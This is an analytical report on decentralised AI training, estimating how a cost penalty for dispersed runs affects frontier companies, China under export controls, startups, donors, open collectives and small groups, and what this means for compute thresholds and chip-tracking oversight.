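Developers who train in 8-bit arithmetic could perform about 50% more operations per second with the same chips. Epoch AI's data-centre database entry *Huawei Horinger* implies that one H100-equivalent is rated at about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second. Epoch AI assumes that a leading site achieves 30% of that speed, which gives a useful rate of 6 × 10^14 operations per second instead of 4 × 10^14.

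### Frontier companies

By Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's frontier lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These estimates are very uncertain, and Google DeepMind could have had anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and the rest to serve users, so the table assumes that each company could use half of its fleet for one run. This assumption is generous, because Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

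These companies could afford almost any penalty. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. Renting chips for it at late-2026 prices would cost about $950 million. Splitting the run across a few data centres, with a K of 1.1, would add $95 million, or 0.2% of OpenAI's compute budget for 2026. A K of 6 would bring the total to $5.7 billion, about a ninth of that budget.

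But a company with a large enough site has no reason to pay even the smaller amount. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, has the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's data, and could repeat the Grok 4 run in 13 days. Splitting a run across sites becomes attractive only when no single site can power it, and fast links between the company's own sites then keep K close to 1. Epoch AI thinks such companies are unlikely to train over the ordinary internet, because they can afford to build more efficient data centres.

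### States, with and without export controls

China is the most important case of a state under chip export controls. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total available to Chinese users at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million:

| Source of chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Legal foreign purchases | 460,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 |
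| Made in China | 904,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 |

A second, independent estimate, inferred from the computing that Chinese models need, is almost the same. ChinaTalk still considers the total reliable only to within an order of magnitude, mainly because smuggling and foreign rentals are hard to observe.

Other data broadly match the more visible parts of this count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute at just over 5%, or a little over a million H100-equivalents. This figure excludes smuggled and rented chips, and Huawei is the only Chinese chipmaker it covers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a higher median estimate for smuggled chips of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

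The chips inside China are equivalent to about 1.8 million H100s, roughly the computing power that OpenAI alone used at the end of 2025. Many companies own these chips and need them to run their own products, so the government could hardly devote them all to one model. The table is based on a quarter of them, which is only a guess at what the government might assemble.

How much a quarter of China's chips could achieve depends mostly on the links between sites. If the government joined a few large sites with dedicated fibre, K would be about 1.1 and the run could match a colocated one of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, which is within the range for frontier companies. Over ordinary links between tens of sites, the run would match a colocated one of only 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Alibaba's data centre in Zhangbei, which has the equivalent of about 130,000 H100s in Epoch AI's data, could do that much in 90 days by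 itself, so pooling a quarter of the country's chips over slow links would gain almost nothing.

The same arithmetic applies to smuggled chips, which may be hard to gather into large clusters because Nvidia wouldn't service them there. By ChinaTalk's median estimate, all the smuggled chips, spread over tens of sites with slow links, would be equivalent to about 133,000 chips in a single cluster.

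Chip quality may further limit China's ability to absorb the penalty. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese chips deliver their rated performance, and about half of the country's stock comes from Chinese makers. Production is also small. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it can't get enough fast memory.

Chip imports now need approval from Beijing as well as Washington. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026 but has since stopped shipping them, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had withheld approval for large imports. An H200 is as fast as an H100 at arithmetic, so the waiting chips would add a third to the mainland's stock of computing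 power.

Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. In a single cluster, that many chips could perform 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. Epoch AI estimates that training ByteDance's Doubao-pro took about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so each of these companies could train a model with that much compute without incurring the low-communication penalty.

Rented chips abroad are another way around the controls. Network delays don't seem to rule them out for large-scale training, although ChinaTalk argues that they probably do. A developer who trains a model entirely inside one foreign data centre doesn't need to exchange gradients with China, and even a run split between countries can tolerate long delays, as INTELLECT-1 did. One commenter on the ChinaTalk article suggests that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad are the larger obstacle.

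Some of the foreign sites are bigger than any that Epoch AI lists in China. DayOne's campus in Nusajaya, Malaysia, had the equivalent of about 280,000 H100s in April 2026, more than twice as many as Zhangbei. Epoch AI doesn't name the campus's users. A Chinese company that could rent most of a site that size wouldn't need dispersed training, so American rules on who may rent chips would affect it much more than K would.

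States that can buy chips freely have less reason to spread a training run across sites. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes pre-training a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters on shared EU public infrastructure. Smaller states under sanctions have no domestic chip supplier comparable to Huawei, and are probably more like the firms in the next tier than like China.

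### Well-funded firms and wealthy individuals

Firms and individuals with tens of millions of dollars are the most likely to have budgets between P and K × P. Nous Research, for example, had raised about $50 million by mid-2025, according to Kryś and colleagues. At late-2026 rental prices, that would rent about 8,400 H100s for 90 days, enough for a training run of 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is slightly more than the roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI associates with GPT-4 and Llama 3.

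With a K of 3.4, the startup could reach only 8 × 10^24 FLOP for the same money. Matching a colocated run of 10^25 FLOP would cost $65 million, so the startup could afford to train the model on one cluster but not across tens of small sites.

An actor of this size could avoid most of the loss by using fewer, larger sites, so the number of sites matters more than the decision to disperse. Judging by the results of Charles and colleagues at 2.4 billion parameters, eight clusters of about 1,000 chips each would have a learning penalty of around 1.36. If the links were fast enough to keep the chips busy, the $50 million would then reach 1.9 × 10^25. With two to four sites and a K of 1.1, it would reach 2.4 × 10^25.

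Developers have trained leading models on budgets of this size. Comments from Anthropic suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI estimates that it took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. But a startup that spent all its funding on one run would have nothing left for staff or experiments, so in practice $50 million of funding would support a much smaller run.

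Donors can also pay for training. The Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation gave computing time to Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford University. *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (Open Athena, 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model that uses 23 billion of its parameters for each token. The organisers planned to train it on about 18 trillion tokens and finish pre-training on 1 December 2026.

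Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Stanford's Marin run uses 11 of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks, each with 72 chips, for about three months and takes 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Renting those 792 chips for 90 days would cost about $12 million at the September price for the similar B200.

One donor's gift of 11 racks therefore supports a run with more than five times the compute of Covenant-72B, the largest run over the public internet. If the same number of chips had been spread over tens of sites, with a K of 3.4, the gift would have supported the equivalent of a colocated run of only 8 × 10^23 FLOP.

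A richer donor with $1 billion could buy slightly more compute than Grok 4 used, at $2.74 per chip-hour. But using it all within 90 days would take 170,000 H100s, which few sellers could supply, and large clusters were already scarce in late 2026. A donor who wants to train that quickly may therefore have to accept a dispersed run despite having the money for a colocated one. At a K of 3.4, $1 billion spent on a dispersed run would produce about as good a model as $290 million spent on one cluster.

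### Open collectives

Whether open collectives can absorb the penalty depends mainly on how much hardware they can gather. At the end of 2025, the largest active network that Epoch AI found was Templar, which trained Covenant-72B. Epoch put Templar's effective speed at about 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, compared with 3 × 10^20 for a frontier site such as Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Atlanta, making the frontier site about 300 times as fast.

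In that ratio, an operation on the network counts the same as one on the cluster. With a K of 3.4, the gap widens from about 300-fold to 1,100-fold. In 90 days the network would perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP, but the resulting model would be no better than one from a colocated run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP. This may overcorrect a little, because the network's effective speed may already exclude time spent waiting. Counting only the learning penalty of 2.3 for 32 replicas, the equivalent colocated run would be 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

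But Templar's actual speed was probably much lower. The computation in each round of Covenant-72B's training works out to only about 7 × 10^16 FLOP per second, a thirteenth of Epoch AI's figure. That figure is close to the combined rated 8-bit speed of all the chips in the run, so it may be a theoretical maximum.

Epoch AI's comparison with older networks supports the same conclusion. It suggests that the largest training networks could grow at least 30-fold, based on the smaller of its reference points, the volunteer project Folding@home. Folding@home peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second, which is about 30 times the lower estimate for Templar but less than three times the higher one. At the lower Templar estimate, 90 days would yield about 5 × 10^23 FLOP of useful work. A learning penalty of 2, the joint formula's value for about 17 replicas, would reduce that to about 3 × 10^23 FLOP,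 roughly a seventh of the figure in the table.

Folding@home shows how much computing power volunteers can assemble for a popular cause. Its participants simulated how proteins move, which helps in the search for new drugs. At its peak, the network was faster than the world's 500 leading supercomputers combined. Kryś and colleagues report that it had about 280,000 graphics chips and 4.8 million ordinary processors, and that the graphics chips supplied about 94% of the speed.

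A training run at that speed would perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in roughly three months, about as much as GPT-4's training took. But a K of 10, the middle estimate for 3,000 sites, reduces the effective compute to 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and the low and high estimates of K give 5 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^23, respectively. The true figure could be even lower, because Folding@home had nearly a hundred times as many graphics chips as the 3,000 sites behind these estimates, and a home graphics card can't hold a large model. Kryś and colleagues also warn against converting Folding@home's speed directly into AI training speed, since protein simulation and AI training use chips in very different ways.

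At the useful rate assumed here, about 6,000 H100s would match the peak computing power of Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project in history. Renting them for 90 days would cost about $36 million, which the startup with $50 million could afford. If it found them all in a single cluster, it would also avoid the learning penalty.

Bitcoin is a much higher reference point because it pays its participants. Epoch AI values Bitcoin's infrastructure at about $30 billion, based on the cost of mining equipment and the network's total speed. The same money would buy AI chips and power for a site of about a gigawatt, which could carry out a 3 × 10^27 FLOP training run. The comparison is only about money, since mining chips can't train language models.

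The $30 billion, spread over thousands of sites with slow links, would buy about 3 × 10^26 FLOP at a K of 10, or 8 × 10^25 at a K of 40. The first figure is above the threshold in California's and New York's laws, and the second is just below it. A collective as rich as Bitcoin could therefore train a very large model despite the penalty, but at a K of 10 its $30 billion would buy no more training compute than a company could buy for $3 billion.

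Neither network faced a comparable penalty as it grew. A Bitcoin miner's guesses don't depend on those of other miners, and Folding@home sent out simulations that computers could run separately, so adding a participant to either network didn't make the others less productive. In a training run, each extra replica reduces how much the others contribute, so the networks' sizes are better guides to how many people might join than to what they could train.

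Collectives could recruit far more hardware than they now use. The five largest US cloud and internet companies own more than 70% of the world's AI compute, and Chinese companies own just over 5%, according to Epoch AI. Other owners hold nearly a quarter, or about 5 million H100-equivalents. Training Covenant-72B used about 195 B200s at a time, equivalent to roughly 450 H100s, or about a hundredth of 1% of what those owners hold. Cutting K from 3.4 to 1 would let the collective do 3.4 times as much training with the same chips, while persuading the owners of even 1% of this other capacity to join would multiply its chips by more than 100.

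### Small groups

A small group would naturally start with one server of eight H100s, similar to what each contributor brought to INTELLECT-1. In 90 days the server can perform 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP, about two-fifths of INTELLECT-1's total. K is 1 because all the chips are in one server. The group would need 400 times as much compute to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so it is held back by a lack of compute rather than by the penalty.

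With a somewhat larger budget, such as a $1 million grant, a university department could match the compute of the largest decentralised run by itself, though not that of a frontier company. That run, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which would cost about $900,000 on 154 H100s rented in one cluster for 90 days. The department would not have to find participants or check their work, and its replicas could stay identical.

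The same budgets apply to a criminal group, unless it steals its computing power. Hijacked machines would cost it nothing, so a high K would make the run longer, not more expensive. Judging by the Folding@home comparison, even hundreds of thousands of hijacked home graphics cards would probably reach only about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and the group would have to keep them running together for months.

### Who has a reason to pay

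Even an actor that can afford K gains nothing from a dispersed run if it can get a big enough cluster, unless it has another purpose for dispersing it. Power shortages, export controls or rules can prevent an actor from getting such a cluster. Power is the main obstacle for frontier companies, and export controls matter most for China. For firms and donors, the obstacle is more often a shortage of large clusters to rent.

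The European, Californian and New York thresholds count a dispersed run's extra operations too, so the rules give honest developers little reason to disperse, but developers who want to avoid scrutiny have more reason to. Kryś and colleagues worry about "compute structuring", in which a developer splits one run among several cloud companies so that none of them sees all of it. The penalty would hardly discourage this, since with a K between 1.1 and 1.25, splitting a 10^25-FLOP run would add $2 million to $5 million to a $19 million bill. Transformer suggests that governments could arrange for cloud companies to share their data on customers. That would deter such developers much more than the added cost.

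Startups that train over the internet mostly do so to show that people can pool hardware and build models that no single company controls. The most prominent ones could have afforded a bigger colocated run. Kryś and colleagues estimate that they had raised about $145 million in total by mid-2025. At late-2026 rents, that would pay for 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP on a single cluster, nearly 160 times the compute of Covenant-72B.

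Prime Intellect, which specialises in dispersed training, carried out its larger INTELLECT-3 post-training run in a centralised setting, according to Epoch AI. One company's decision is limited evidence, but it suggests that even specialists in dispersed training will use a cluster when they have one and want the best model they can get.

Access to private data could justify a higher K. Kryś and colleagues point out that people and companies hold far more data than they are willing to hand to an AI developer, including conversations, camera recordings and readings from cars. A dispersed run could use this data without moving it from its owner's site. If the extra data improved the model by more than the penalty held it back, the run would be worthwhile even for participants who could rent a cluster, because the cluster's owner could not have obtained the data.

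For most other people who want a capable model, downloading one is far cheaper than training one. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, had trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported a longer lag of six to seven months in hacking and other cyber skills, where the best open model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Someone who wants to misuse AI can adapt an open-weight model on a small cluster. Splitting this work across several sites would probably lose little efficiency, because post-training needs less communication than pre-training.

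No collective can yet offer a comparable model. A training run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would use only 1/250 of the compute used for Grok 4, and the lower estimate for Templar is about 1/1,900. A criminal group that trained a model from scratch would wait several months for a weaker model than it could download. A university that wants to study how training works would still need its own run, because a downloaded model doesn't include the full record of how its developers made it. Marin publishes such a record as it trains, but it can do this with a single cluster.

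This substitute depends on companies continuing to release their weights. Kryś and colleagues expect that if the main developers of open models stopped, decentralised training would become a more important way for capable models to spread. Older open models would remain available but fall further behind, so more people would have a reason to accept a K of 3 or more.

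## Will the penalty remain a barrier?

For most developers, the penalty for dispersed training is more a delay than a barrier. The compute needed to reach a given capability may be falling about tenfold a year, and at that rate a cost multiplier (K) of 3 sets a developer back by about six months. K could also fall, although nobody has shown that the losses from merging many replicas and from unused work are shrinking. Experts disagree about what this means for oversight, mostly over who holds the chips and how much compute a dangerous model needs.

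### The penalty as a delay

Suppose a model takes C operations to train on one cluster today, and better algorithms and data divide that requirement by g each year. After t years, a dispersed run needs the equivalent of K × C ÷ g^t. That equals today's colocated requirement when g^t = K, so the delay in years is

t = log K ÷ log g

In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI newsletter article from February 2026, Anson Ho's best guess is that g is about 10, counting both pre-training and post-training. He gives an 80% chance that the true value lies between 2 and 50.

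| Yearly fall in required compute (g) | K = 1.25 | K = 3 | K = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4 months | 19 months | 31 months |
| 10-fold (best guess) | 1 month | 6 months | 9 months |
| 50-fold | 3 weeks | 3 months | 5.5 months |

A developer with a fixed set of chips and a K of 6 would need 540 days to match a rival's 90-day colocated run. If the best guess for g is right, the developer could instead wait 284 days for better methods, train for 90 and finish on day 374.

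The range for g is wide because the evidence is poor. Ho found published estimates for pre-training ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Few developers disclose their training compute, and benchmarks become too easy to measure a long trend. One of Ho's earlier papers assumed that all developers have equally good software at any given time, and a critic showed that this could have inflated its estimate of the growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

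Other estimates also vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a 2- to 6-fold improvement a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a Berkeley institute concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, gives one of the highest estimates. It tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach each of several capability levels, then averages the trends using subjective weights. At 60-fold a year, even a K of 6 would mean a delay of only five months. Ho warns that such trends often rest on a handful of models.

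Decentralised projects may also benefit less from software progress than large companies do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 came from switching from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, and from a better balance between model size and training text. Both changes help more as runs get larger. In the paper's experiments, the transformer's advantage grew from 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Ho calculates the paper's overall rate of progress as 2.23-fold a year at 10^23 FLOP, close to the size of the largest internet runs. At that rate, a K of 3 would set a project back 16 months instead of 6. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the rate depends on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude.

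The paper also leaves out most of the gains from better data, which Ho thinks explain much of the recent progress. When the data is public, dispersed projects can use it as easily as anyone else. They can also train on the outputs of stronger models, a technique called distillation. In one early case, distillation preserved 97% of a model's capabilities for 3% of the original compute. Methods that companies keep secret take longer to reach outsiders, which adds to the delay in the table.

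For an open collective, K is a smaller obstacle than the shortage of computing power. By Epoch AI's figures, Templar's network was about 300 times slower than a frontier site. If its speed stayed the same, software progress at 10-fold a year would take 2.5 years to make up the difference. A K of 3.4 would add another six months.

### How far could K fall?

Time spent waiting for the network is the part of K that has improved most clearly. INTELLECT-1's chips computed for about 82% of the time, and Lidin and colleagues raised that to 94.5% with Covenant-72B, a model seven times the size. Eliminating the remaining wait would lower Covenant-72B's K only from 1.53 to 1.44, not counting any learning penalty.

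Runs that split the model across sites have more room to improve. While training, Orion-100B averaged about 65% of the speed of chips in one place, but Cruz reports that it sustained 82% for six hours when no machines joined or left. If it always ran at that speed, and longer intervals between synchronisations raised the share of time it spent training to 98%, as Cruz expects, K would fall from 1.9 to about 1.25, again excluding the learning penalty. However, Macrocosmos used steady machines in five data centres, and it plans to move to interruptible chips and home computers, which will make disruptions harder to avoid.

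Epoch AI estimates how much further existing techniques could stretch an ordinary connection, starting from INTELLECT-1:

1. Rounding to 4 bits instead of 8 halves each message, and sending only a quarter of the values cuts it to a quarter again. The same link could then serve a model eight times as large. Since compute grows with the square of model size, the run could be 64 times as large.
2. INTELLECT-1 computed for 38 minutes and then exchanged data for 7. If training continued during the exchange, the messages could take up to 38 minutes, which suggests room for a model five times as large.
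3. But a larger model would normally train on a larger cluster, which finishes each round sooner. If the model is n times as large, Epoch AI estimates that computing time shrinks by n^0.7 while the exchange takes n times as long. The two are equal when n is about 2.7, which Epoch AI rounds down to 2. That allows another fourfold increase in compute.

Together, these steps would allow a run 256 times the size of INTELLECT-1, or about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so Epoch AI is optimistic that bandwidth won't limit decentralised training soon. But the calculation is about how large a model the links can support, and both kinds of compression can make the model learn less per operation. Epoch AI expects that loss to be modest, partly because INTELLECT-1's benchmark scores are similar to those of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which used a similar amount of compute. This is weak evidence, since the Qwen model specialises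 in programming and the two models were trained on different text.

Unlike utilisation, redundancy has not improved, and it was higher for Covenant-72B than for INTELLECT-1. Better checking might reduce rejected work, but an open network still needs spare machines to replace those that leave.

The learning penalty shrinks as models grow when there are up to eight replicas. With 64 replicas, the only controlled evidence comes from very small models, where the penalty was still large. Cruz, who has reason to be optimistic, thinks adding full replicas brings diminishing returns "beyond a couple dozen nodes".

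In one pair of tests, however, the penalty grew with model size. The DiLoCoX method ended with a loss 5% higher than ordinary training's for a 1.3-billion-parameter model and 8% higher for a 107-billion-parameter one, according to figures in *Import AI 418* (Clark, 2025). Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, notes that the developers did not disclose how much text they used and that the models were probably far from fully trained. The two gaps are therefore weak evidence about fully trained models, but they are a reason not to assume that increasing model size will remove the penalty. Clark suspects that centralised training will always be better.

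A method that helps dispersed runs lowers K only if it helps them more than it helps colocated runs. Kryś and colleagues point out that large companies can quickly adopt any innovation from decentralised training that gives them an advantage. DiLoCo's outer optimiser, for example, also improves training on a single cluster.

A shift toward reinforcement learning could lower the average K without any new method. If half of a model's colocated chip-hours go to pre-training, with a K of 3.4, and half to reinforcement learning, with a K near 1, the whole project has a K of about 2.2. Transformer identifies this shift as the development most likely to make dispersed training a problem for governments, although Ege Erdil cautions that researchers still understand this kind of training poorly.

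### Will decentralised runs catch up?

The largest decentralised runs grew 600,000-fold between 2020 and late 2025, or about 20-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Frontier runs grew about 5-fold a year. If both trends held, the gap would shrink fourfold each year and close in about five and a half years, in mid-2031. (That corresponds to a gap of about 2,000-fold. The rounder figure of 1,000 that Epoch AI also gives would close in five years.)

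Epoch AI doubts that this will happen, because decentralised projects would have to gather an enormous number of chips. From the sizes of Folding@home and Bitcoin, it infers that today's largest networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. With longer training runs, total compute could increase 50- to 5,000-fold. Much of the world's idle hardware is out of reach, and frontier companies have no reason to contribute theirs.

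Epoch AI concludes that the fast growth could last another three to six years, but its own numbers imply a shorter period. At 20-fold a year, runs would grow 50-fold in 1.3 years and 5,000-fold in 2.8. Three to six years would fit growth of about fourfold a year, but that is how fast decentralised runs are gaining on the frontier, not how fast they are growing. Unless the available hardware also expands quickly, the projects would run out of it well before they caught up.

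Growth already seems to have slowed. Covenant-72B used only 1.7 times the compute of Consilience, and no later run over the internet appears to have used more. Twenty-fold growth from Consilience would have produced a run of about 6 × 10^24 FLOP by late 2026, about 12 times the size of Covenant-72B. The trend is bound to be uneven because it is based on only a few projects, and one well-funded run could restore it.

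A decentralised network that caught up in compute would still produce worse models. With the sixfold penalty that Epoch AI suggests for 10,000 sites, matching the frontier in quality would take another 1.3 years at the same growth rates. The delay is longer if networks grow by adding sites instead of enlarging them. Under the formula that Charles and colleagues fitted, 20 times as many equal sites do only 9.7 times as much effective training (20^0.76). Decentralised runs would then gain on the frontier about twofold a year instead of fourfold, and would take over 11 years to close a 2,000-fold gap. Growing that way for so long would require impossibly many sites, so any network that did catch up would have to recruit much larger sites.

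Slower growth in frontier training compute would help decentralised projects more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also puts that growth at about 5-fold a year, but spending has risen more slowly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that, as of November 2026, compute spending was growing 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI. If frontier runs grew only 3-fold a year while decentralised ones kept growing 20-fold, the gap would close in four years. Spending is an imperfect guide to the size of training runs, because it includes the cost of serving users and newer chips do more work per dollar.

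### What the dispute over oversight depends on

Heim and Pilz told Transformer in March 2025 that only around a dozen companies could supply a frontier run. This reassurance depends on chip ownership staying concentrated and on frontier models continuing to need huge amounts of compute. It doesn't require a high K, so it would hold even if dispersal added no cost.

The second condition is more likely to hold for frontier models than for models of any fixed capability. A model that needs 5 × 10^26 FLOP today, about as much as Grok 4 took, would need 5 × 10^24 in two years if g is 10. Training it for 90 days takes about 160,000 H100s today but would then take 1,600, or 4,800 with a K of 3. Far more than a dozen companies could obtain that many chips. Heim and Pilz can therefore be right that governments will know who is training the leading models, even as many others become able to train a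 model as capable as today's leaders.

Transformer also suggests that linking many small data centres would require large fibre projects, which governments could easily notice. Low-communication methods weaken this argument because they let developers use existing, slower links. How much they weaken it depends on how high K is over those links.

Epoch AI bases its position mainly on the supply of chips, since it thinks developers with enough hardware could make up for the penalty. A payment scheme that attracted far more chip owners would undermine this view, but a lower K alone would not. Epoch AI also thinks decentralised training would make regulation harder even if it stays behind the frontier, because rules that rely on large data centres could not cover models small enough for such networks to train.

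Kryś and colleagues are more worried about thresholds and detection, because they expect compute structuring to become easier and more people to take part in advanced training. Those concerns depend on K being low enough for the developer to accept, which it already is for a few large sites. But Kryś and colleagues also expect large companies to keep their lead and export controls to remain useful, because dispersal doesn't reduce the compute a model needs.

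*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) takes the most pessimistic of these positions, and it considers a much stricter kind of oversight, an international agreement that would ban training above a compute threshold and move all large clusters into monitored data centres. Barnett argues that the agreement would work only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters and any model trained below the threshold is safe. Dispersed training threatens the first condition. Software progress threatens both, because it lets developers train dangerous models with less compute and on smaller clusters.

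A high K makes it harder to replace one monitored cluster with many unmonitored ones, but the protection it gives is fixed, while software progress compounds every year. Barnett cites estimates of 3- to 60-fold progress a year. He rates the effects of software progress as almost impossible to reverse, and those of dispersed training as "difficult" to reverse. If software progress continues, he expects compute-based controls to become infeasible eventually, for example when a single consumer chip is enough to train a dangerous model.

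Barnett prefers to act before training because a finished model is much harder to control. Training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, and nobody can yet prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. A government that shares this concern has to care about a delay of six months. A government that mainly wants the leading companies to publish safety plans and report incidents can rely on those companies being few and well known.

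Governments could also try to keep K high. Barnett suggests that limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters might be enough, and sites too small to hold the whole model do incur an extra penalty. If that failed, governments could monitor smaller clusters too, but this would be harder and more intrusive. Barnett also proposes restricting research on dispersed training, although he expects the restrictions would be hard to enforce and verify.

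### Why chip tracking gains from a high penalty

Chip tracking follows the hardware, so it doesn't depend on a training run happening in one place. It also becomes more effective as K rises, because a dispersed run needs K times as many chips to finish in the same time.

A tracking system can therefore miss some chips and still be useful. Suppose 100,000 chips are unaccounted for. Even if someone could gather all of them into one dispersed run, the chips would do the work of 80,000 colocated chips at a K of 1.25, about 33,000 at a K of 3 and about 17,000 at a K of 6. Gathering them would also involve more sellers, owners and staff, any of whom might reveal the project.

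Software progress quickly uses up this margin. If a model takes 30,000 chips on one cluster today, it takes 90,000 dispersed chips at a K of 3. A year later, with a g of 10, the same capability takes 9,000 dispersed chips. Tracking would have to become about ten times as complete each year to keep preventing anyone from training a model that capable.

Ansari rates chip registries, which would record each advanced chip from factory to disposal, as feasible in the near term. Fewer than two dozen plants made advanced chips in 2023, so a registry would have few factories to cover. Software that checks a chip's location is also feasible in the near term. It measures how long the chip takes to answer a trusted server, which limits how far away the chip can be because no signal can travel faster than light. Ansari cites an estimate that such a system would cost less than $1 million over several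 years.

Meters built into chips to count their operations would take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop them and another 4 years before enough chips had them. At the best guess for g, a K of 6 provides only nine months of delay over that period.

Limits on the connections between chips depend much more directly on K. They would let chips communicate quickly only within an approved group, so that nobody could assemble a large cluster from chips sold separately. Ansari considers such limits speculative and reports doubts about their long-term value, because developers are getting better at training over slow links. As K over those links falls, the limits lose their effect, while a registry still records how many chips each owner has.

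Registries work best for chips that have not yet been sold. Barnett judges new chips considerably easier to track than those already in use, and smuggled chips may have left no records. He recommends selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and offering them cloud access instead, which would keep the chips in a few large data centres. It would also reduce the privately owned hardware that open collectives hope to recruit, whatever their K.
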